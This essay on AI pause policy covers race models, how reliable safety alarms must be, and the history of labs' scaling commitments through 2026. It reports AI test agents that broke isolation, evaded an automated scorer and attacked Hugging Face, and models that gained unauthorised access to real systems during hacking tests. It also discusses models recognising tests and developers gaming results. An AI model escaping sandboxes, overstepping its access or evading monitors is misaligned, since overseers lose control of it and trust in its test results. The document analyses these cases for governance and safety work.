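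Pausing makes sense for equally advanced firms only if safety isn't too far behind. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 12 percent and lowers its rival's by 6 percent, safety advances at half the firms' full speed, and the firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. Being ahead of safety carries a 5 percent annual hazard of catastrophe. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, keeping level with safety is worth 14.3 times current annual profits to each firm, and racing forever is worth 11.1 times. If the firms start level with safety and race for 3.6 years, safety will need a 3.6-year pause to catch up, and the hazard will continue throughout. Starting that pause is therefore worth no more to them than continuing to race. If they race any longer before pausing, they will keep racing until the catastrophe, although both would have preferred never to get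 so far ahead of safety.

This is the clearest case in these models of stopping later being harder than stopping now. It arises without lobbying, weakness of will or loss of control over knowledge, but it depends on the firms counting only their lost profits. Anyone who also counted the lives lost would want to pause well beyond that point, so a government could still have good reason to force a halt that neither firm would choose.

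The model also reverses Tan's conclusion about danger, since a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. The results differ because a firm's pause in this model can lead its rival to pause too, whereas Tan's players assume the rival will deploy. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden inside a company for a while, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds.

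A second model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats stopping as permanent and assumes that only further development is dangerous. A catastrophe again ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until the catastrophe. Better monitoring can create a different problem, because each firm wants its rival to stop first. If each thinks the other is likely to be a type that never stops, they always race to the end, even when both would gladly have stopped together.

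### Whether a pause would ever end

Some people worry instead that a pause might be impossible to lift. One danger Bostrom lists is that a brief moratorium could become permanent. The same mechanisms that entrench a technology could entrench a ban, as researchers move to other fields, regulators build careers on enforcement, and companies selling older systems profit from keeping newer ones off the market. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who already suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the established AI firms.

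Nuclear power is the usual precedent for a long halt. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, and much of the experience needed to build them disappeared. But there was no general ban, and high costs and slow growth in electricity demand contributed as much as fear did. Pauses in biology have been shorter. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and most of the work resumed within about two years under new safety guidelines. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017. Both pauses were narrow, and an influential group of scientists wanted to resume the work. Even more people would press for AI development to restart, but an AI pause would also cover much more work.

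Bostrom also has the common worry that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later. The researcher Katja Grace replies in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that pausing once is more likely to make the next pause easier, because governments would already have built the systems for it and the public would have seen its own influence over technology. Grace also doubts that anyone can pause at the last moment, because development continues during the time it takes to stop, and waiting until everyone is confident that current models are dangerous means starting much too late.

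Commenters on the essay disputed both points. One noted that the restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic provoked opposition that could make similar measures harder to impose next time. Another thought an early pause was about as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them. A third pointed to recent US restrictions on new AI models as evidence that a government can act fast, and argued that telling the big American companies to stop would achieve most of what a full pause would. But those restrictions applied to releasing models, not developing them, and an agreement with China would take much longer. Grace's point about time therefore applies most strongly to an international pause, which is the kind that would matter most.

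Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but doubts that a permanent ban is even possible, because algorithms would keep improving and some country or secret project would eventually evade it. If so, two worries about a pause, that it will be evaded and that it will last forever, cannot both come true. Among the costs Carlsmith takes most seriously are that even a temporary pause could last long enough in law-abiding countries to give others the lead, and that enforcing a pause worldwide could concentrate power dangerously. Carlsmith still favours building the ability to restrain AI development, but accepts that these costs may outweigh the benefits of a particular pause.

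Carlsmith would prefer a system for deciding at each new level of capability whether development may continue. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's safety evidence without passing its secrets to competitors. An international body would find this much harder, because the United States would probably assume that anything it showed inspectors would reach China. Rival countries might therefore agree on a halt but not on how to end it, which makes an indefinite pause more plausible than the history of biology suggests.

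The more benefits an endless pause would give up, the more one should fear it. In the running example, stopping for good after stage one loses only 0.88, while going on and being unable to stop loses 6.86. If stage two added 30 to the value of the future instead of 3, it would be worth taking even if stage three were certain to follow, and an endless pause would lose 27.

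## Choosing the observations that should change the decision

Anyone who plans to continue now and stop later has to say what would make them stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without explaining what would make a pause necessary. Without a stated condition, developers who want to continue can always say that the time to pause has not come. A trigger is such a condition, an observation named in advance that switches the policy from continuing to slowing or stopping, or back.

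### How good an alarm has to be

In the running example, stopping after two stages is worth 106, and surviving stage three would bring 109. The planner should therefore go on only if the risk of stage three is below 2.75 percent. Suppose the risk is either 1 or 19 percent, with equal chances. The average is 10 percent, so without further evidence the planner should stop. Evidence can justify going on only if it lowers the chance of the dangerous case from 50 percent to below about 9.7 percent, where the average risk reaches the break-even point:

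0.097 × 19% + 0.903 × 1% ≈ 2.75%

Now suppose a safety test sounds an alarm in 80 percent of dangerous cases and, falsely, in 20 percent of safe ones. If the alarm stays silent, the chance of danger falls to 20 percent, and the average risk is

0.2 × 19% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.6%

If the alarm doesn't ring, the risk is less than half what it was originally but still too high. The planner should therefore stop whether or not it rings, which makes the test useless for this decision. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch about 91 percent of dangerous cases for the absence of an alarm to justify continuing.

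Eliminating false alarms would not be enough, because most of the loss comes from missed dangers. Continuing development gains 1.91 if the technology is safe and loses 17.71 if it is dangerous, so a missed danger does about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The last column below compares stopping at once with continuing only if the alarm does not go off.

| Dangerous cases caught | False alarms in safe cases | Risk if the alarm is silent | Gain over stopping at once |
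|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4.6% | −1.01 |
| 80% | None | 4.0% | −0.82 |
| 95% | 20% | 2.1% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 50% | 1.4% | 0.39 |

The alarm in the bottom row rings in half of all safe cases, yet it is the most useful of the four.

Whether a test is useful also depends on what the planner believed beforehand. The 80 percent test can change the decision only if the planner initially put the chance of the dangerous case between about 3 and 30 percent. Whatever the test shows, the planner should continue if that chance was below the range and stop if it was above. So even if two people agree on how reliable a test is, only one of them may have a reason to wait for the result.

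Two weak tests can sometimes replace a strong one. If two tests are each 80 percent accurate and make independent errors, both give no warning in 4 percent of dangerous cases and 64 percent of safe ones, and the risk after two such results is 2.1 percent. But if the tests make the same errors, for instance because a dangerous system recognises both of them and behaves well, the second adds no information.

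### A launch that depends on test results

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a model with a series of tests. When AGI first exists, the risk of launching it is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety research then lowers the risk, whatever it is, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

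Safety research alone lowers the average risk from 50 to 40 percent by the first test. A pass reduces the estimate to 24 percent by Bayes's rule, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. After three passes in a row, the estimate is 8.5 percent, compared with 26 percent from research alone.

The best policy in this model is a rule for deciding, at each point, whether to launch now or wait for more safety research and perhaps another test. Bostrom finds it by working backwards, as with the Bellman equation, but the situation now includes the developer's beliefs about the seven possible risks. The launch typically comes within a year or two if the tests go well, and later if the system keeps failing. Testing improves the expected outcome only slightly, partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. It helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the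 results.

These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. If the two risks were equally likely at first and neither changed, it would take about 20 passes in a row to make the lower risk ten times as likely as the higher one. Such tests may be good enough for Bostrom's planner, who sometimes launches at a risk of around 20 percent, but not for a planner with a limit of 2.75 percent. In the running example, such a test would catch only 19 percent of dangerous cases, so the second planner would need 12 independent passes in a row before continuing. People who accept less risk, because they count future generations or expect smaller benefits, therefore need much better tests.

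### Signals that come in time

Water engineers have long had to choose triggers for projects that take decades to build. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes the approach of the Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands against floods and drought. The programme uses dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method in which planners map out several possible sequences of measures and switch between them as conditions change.

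The planners first ask under what conditions the present measure, such as a dike of a certain height, will stop being good enough. They then take the time when those conditions would arise and subtract the time needed to prepare and build the next measure. This gives the last safe moment to decide on it. Finally, they choose quantities to monitor, called signposts, and a critical value for each that should be reached before that moment.

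A good signpost is measurable, timely and reliable, convinces the people who must act, and fits the way their institutions make decisions. These requirements can conflict. Flood damage convinces people, but it depends on many things besides the climate, and extreme floods are too rare to reveal a trend in time. Measurements closer to the cause often give an earlier signal. In simulations with 4 °C of warming by 2100, half the runs showed a clear trend in the yearly shortage of rain between about 2025 and 2035. The programme also monitors alarms at storm surge barriers, which are more frequent than closures. For AI, the equivalent would be to count near misses and blocked attempts at sabotage instead of waiting for serious harm.

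Haasnoot and colleagues also ask for stronger evidence when acting costs more. A weak signal is enough to begin research or preparations, but a large investment usually requires a strong one. However, if a flood defence takes 20 to 30 years to build and finishing it late would be disastrous, it may be right to act on a weak signal or to decide without waiting for any signal.

AI leaves much less time. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the computing power used to train the top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power nearly 14-fold a year.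 If governments needed a year to halt development, they would have to set the trigger at about a fourteenth of the dangerous level. If progress then became twice as fast, the same trigger would give them only six months.

A warning that comes too late to prevent stage three counts as a miss. Suppose an alarm eventually rings in 95 percent of dangerous cases, but a tenth of these warnings are too late. The alarm then protects the planner in only 85.5 percent of dangerous cases, below the 91 percent needed.

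A clear, early signal is useless if nobody acts on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, describes an accident near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The hazard was visible and anyone could have stopped the escalator, but doing so was nobody's job. A trigger should therefore name both the observation and the person who must act on it.

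### Alarms that someone wants to silence

A developer who profits from continuing has a reason to avoid an alarm. Suppose again that a test catches 95 percent of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of safe ones, so a single clean result justifies continuing. If the developer may run the test three times and report only the best result, a dangerous system gets a clean report about 14 percent of the time. The risk after a clean report rises from 2.1 to 3.3 percent, and continuing is no longer justified. Whoever sets the trigger should therefore specify the tests in advance and require developers to report every result.

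AI systems may also interfere with the tests, and a score is a poor trigger for changing the decision if the system being tested can influence it. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with reduced safeguards. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Perez recounts that they set up a message board, broke out onto the internet and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators concluded that the attack was mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked.

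### When to start again

If stopping and restarting are costly, each decision needs its own threshold. Suppose that halting stage three once it is under way costs 0.5, and so does restarting it after a halt. The planner should then halt only if the risk rises above 3.2 percent and restart only if it falls below 2.3 percent. Between those levels, the planner should leave things as they are. With a single threshold, small changes in the estimate could make development stop and restart repeatedly. Avinash Dixit showed in 1989 that when news keeps arriving, investors should leave a wider gap between the thresholds than switching costs alone would justify, because waiting before a costly switch can be worthwhile.

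Restarting also takes a different kind of evidence. Incidents end when people switch a system off, so a month without incidents after a halt doesn't show that the system is safe. Developers need to find the cause of the problem and show that they have fixed it. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models after the US government objected to a method of bypassing their safeguards. Access returned in stages after the company trained a filter that blocked the method. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents on AI and found that none fully explains when a halted system may resume.

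Scher and colleagues want a global halt to the development of superintelligence. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include years of proven success in alignment research (research on making AI do what people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are demanding but vague, and governments could argue for years about what counts as success or consensus. Such vagueness gives people more reason to fear that a pause will never end.

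### Candidate triggers for AI

Each of five possible triggers tests a different part of the argument for continuing now and stopping later.

| Trigger | Assumption it tests | How it could come too late |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a set level of capability | The danger still lies ahead | Developers discover the capability only after they have trained the system |
| A serious incident | Today's risks are smaller than the benefits | The first serious incident is the catastrophe |
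| AI takes over AI research | Stopping will still be possible | Progress becomes too fast for anyone to arrange a halt |
| Developers fail to show that the next step is safe | The next step's benefits exceed its risks | The check comes after the risky step |
| Tests can no longer measure the danger | People will notice the danger in time | Testers don't realise that their tests have stopped working |

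Capability thresholds are easiest to enforce when they refer to computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². But at the rate of algorithmic progress they use, a training run at a fixed limit in two years would be as capable as one nine times larger today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, so they set their limit low enough to rule out new training runs as large as those behind some existing models.

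Testing finished systems measures capability more directly, but the results come later. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until then to pause, because once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Their objection is strongest if dangerous abilities appear suddenly. If abilities grow smoothly, tests of weaker systems can give enough warning, as long as the threshold is far enough below the dangerous level.

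Incidents are more persuasive than computing limits. Amodei says the Hugging Face attack was one of two developments that convinced him AI progress must slow down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the attack came early enough to warn anyone who can slow development within a few months, but perhaps too late for governments that need years to negotiate a treaty.

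The attack also shows how slowly the facts can emerge. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. According to Perez, early accounts described a single system going astray, and the full reports came out five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that in about 80 percent nobody stopped the system. When AI agents could have been stopped but weren't, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means. An incident can therefore give people a clear reason to stop a system without their being able to do so. The absence of incidents is weak evidence about dangers that appear only in stronger systems.

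The extent to which AI research is automated is a weak indicator of how dangerous AI is, but a strong one of how much time the other triggers will leave to act. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's conclusion that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. Scher and colleagues would stop development before AI can automate this research, because AI with that ability could find algorithms that make up for limits on chips. But it is hard to say when research counts as automated, and the companies that would have to stop hold most of the data.

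A fixed waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to measure automation. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If each generation of models has to wait for the one before, there can be at most 26 generations a year. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six generations a year. Such a rule makes little difference while generations are many months apart, but it would limit the pace if AI speeds development up. Its value depends on what testers can learn in that time, and 14 days is much shorter than the five weeks it took to get a full account of the Hugging Face attack.

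If the decision to stop depends on capability thresholds, incidents or research automation, development continues until someone observes a warning. Under a requirement to show safety, it continues only if there is evidence that it is safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes checkpoints during the development of each model, for example before developers connect it to the internet. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present positive evidence of safety to the project's board.

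The running example shows when this reversal makes sense. With an average risk of 10 percent, the planner should stop unless the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If the average risk were already below 2.75 percent, those who wanted to stop would need to provide the evidence. If stage three added 30 to the value of the future instead of 3, both possible risks would be acceptable, and a strict safety requirement would only delay the benefits.

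The weak point of a safety case is its evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls for safety cases because tests are unreliable and nobody can see how AI systems reach their decisions, but a safety case would have to rely largely on the same tests. A strict board might therefore never approve anything, and a lenient one might approve a dangerous system because its developers argued well.

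Losing the ability to measure danger should itself be a reason to stop. In the running example, the planner is justified in continuing while the alarm is silent if it catches 95 percent of dangerous cases. If newer systems get better at recognising the test and the alarm catches only 90 percent, the planner should stop even if the alarm is still silent.

Testers can check for this by deliberately building systems with known dangerous tendencies and seeing whether the alarm detects them. To be 95 percent confident that it catches at least the required 91 percent, they would need it to catch 34 out of 34 such systems. This is feasible, but the planted dangers may be easier to detect than real ones, especially in systems more capable than today's.

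Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. They would be better placed than the public to notice that the tests had become unreliable. But developers may be reluctant to treat unreliable tests as a reason to stop, because they are not evidence that a particular system is dangerous. In the running example, a planner who no longer trusts the alarm has to go back to assuming the average risk of 10 percent, which is nearly four times the limit.

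## Triggers and slowdown commitments in AI development, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to begin a six-month pause at once, so the letter named no trigger. It urged developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, four months later.

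### Promises to pause at a threshold

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to keep training more capable models only while its precautions kept up with their abilities. It grouped the precautions into AI Safety Levels. This system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the precautions fall behind, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

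Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that companies jointly promise to pause. Whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and tell the other companies, which would pause related work. They would all resume only after putting suitable precautions in place.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted their own threshold policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 committed the company to stop developing any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 listed putting development or deployment on hold as one possible response if a model neared a dangerous ability before the precautions were ready. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't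 keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

These policies affected companies' decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore applied the stricter precautions of Safety Level 3 and released the model. OpenAI took a similar step two months later with its ChatGPT agent. Neither company had to pause, because each considered its safeguards ready.

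But Anthropic had also made its own requirement easier to meet. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it narrowed the Level 3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees skilled enough to steal a model. Anthropic argued that too few employees could do this to affect the risk much. That may be right, but a requirement does little to constrain a company that can revise it just before having to meet it.

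### From named tests to judgement

Anthropic's first policy came fairly close to having triggers in the strict sense. The company specified tests beforehand and left a sixfold safety margin in effective computing power, so that a model would reach the trigger well before it became dangerous. At the growth rate of nearly 14-fold a year given in the previous section, that margin provides about eight months' warning.

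Anthropic dropped the margin in October 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. Instead, its staff would have to argue, using the best evidence available at the time, that a model was still far enough from the threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one.

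Each change had a sensible reason, since fixing a test in advance does not make it a good test. But together the changes replaced an observation that outsiders could check with a judgement by the company. By version 3, Anthropic was saying that it could not specify in detail beforehand which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

### What version 3 kept and dropped

Version 3 took effect in February 2026 and ended the unconditional promise to pause.

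| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, whatever rivals do | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Capability thresholds | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry, with a separate and less demanding plan for Anthropic |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

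Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning mainly one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second situation, every competitor with such a model can already make a strong argument of this kind, and Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It makes no promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, although a race is most dangerous then.

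Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but wanted to prepare for it. Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule supports this reasoning. But in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that credibly commits to slowing down leads its rivals to slow down too, and a promise that lapses whenever a rival is close cannot have that effect.

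People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the earlier policy as a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. On that reading, the promise was never as strong as it sounded, so anyone who relied on it overestimated the chance that Anthropic would stop.

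The other two companies had made their promises conditional earlier. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would announce the change and remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote the same year that its use of the precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI still promised to halt further development if AI improved itself so quickly that models advanced five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The halt would last until OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards, but it would come very late, because models would already have been advancing at that pace for months.

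### The call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, because developers would have had little use for the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Using them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

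This is a good argument about alignment research, but the 2023 letter also called for shared rules, outside audits and stronger government oversight. Amodei's own plan consists largely of such measures, and companies and governments could have started setting them up while the models were still weak.

Two observations changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thinks every leading company should behave as if the attack had been its own failure, because similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. His plan has three steps:

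1. Each company takes in outside evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety promises, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competition law makes some of this difficult, so they would need help from governments.
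3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Musk both supported Amodei's call. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Amodei wanted the US government to exempt the companies from competition law so that they could coordinate. The White House later recommended measures similar to the evaluators for the whole industry.

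The support shows that the leaders of rival companies no longer treated slowing down as unthinkable, but not that any of them would accept a particular loss of speed. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but having evaluators doesn't by itself slow development.

### Whether anyone would notice

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models. According to a commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Its best tests of whether AI could do AI research were no longer informative because the models had reached the top of the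 scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists other ways the company could be wrong, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

In October, METR, which tests AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

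This is troubling for anyone who plans to stop later. If risk is low because models are weak, it will rise as they improve, and the company's methods would then have to detect the increase. The review is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

Incidents can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case, from January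 2026, only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A rule requiring a slowdown after such an incident would have taken effect seven months late in the fourth case.

### A threshold with a number

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the easiest to check, because it includes a number. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, models cross the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

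Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose the computing power used for training normally triples each year and better methods add another factor of three. The normal yearly gain is then 3 × 3 = 9, and at double the pace it is 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal improvement in methods.

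*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for better methods to arrive two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both research work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much work done. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

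A doubling of overall progress is a late signal, because by the time anyone sees it, AI may already have made researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of development. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

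In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the separate assessment of Anthropic's pace, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In its stock market filing that week, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

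With a range from 1.3 to 3, nobody can say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below two. The earlier reasoning about alarms suggests acting before the central estimate reaches the threshold, since a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. If Anthropic acted as soon as a similar range of error included a doubling, it would act at a central estimate of about 1.3.

Outsiders also cannot determine whether a developer has reached its own trigger. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern in a race, but the removal means the public has to trust METR's judgement.

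### What the November measures would achieve

In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. The law would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting US states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obey the law.

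The speed limit is the 60- to 90-day waiting period already described, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also get longer, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

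He continued to reject a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. His promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe otherwise isn't a trigger, because it depends on a change of belief and he doesn't say what evidence would cause one.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how long these measures would delay advanced AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

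| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The total delay can be longer than one waiting period because the wait applies again to each new model. But it grows slowly, since researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are the middle of a wide range of outcomes. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

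The six-week postponement achieves much less. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the delay is slightly longer. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the postponement, so most progress continues. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead over its rivals and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

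None of these measures would gain close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would take a waiting period of almost six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because in Gould and Bostock's results the delay to superintelligence per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 days for a 60-day wait. The agency's power to lengthen the wait is therefore the most important part of the proposal, and Amodei leaves its use to the agency's discretion.

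The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop rather than slow down, and that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85. Even if six more generations of models remain before the critical point, as Häggström supposes, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

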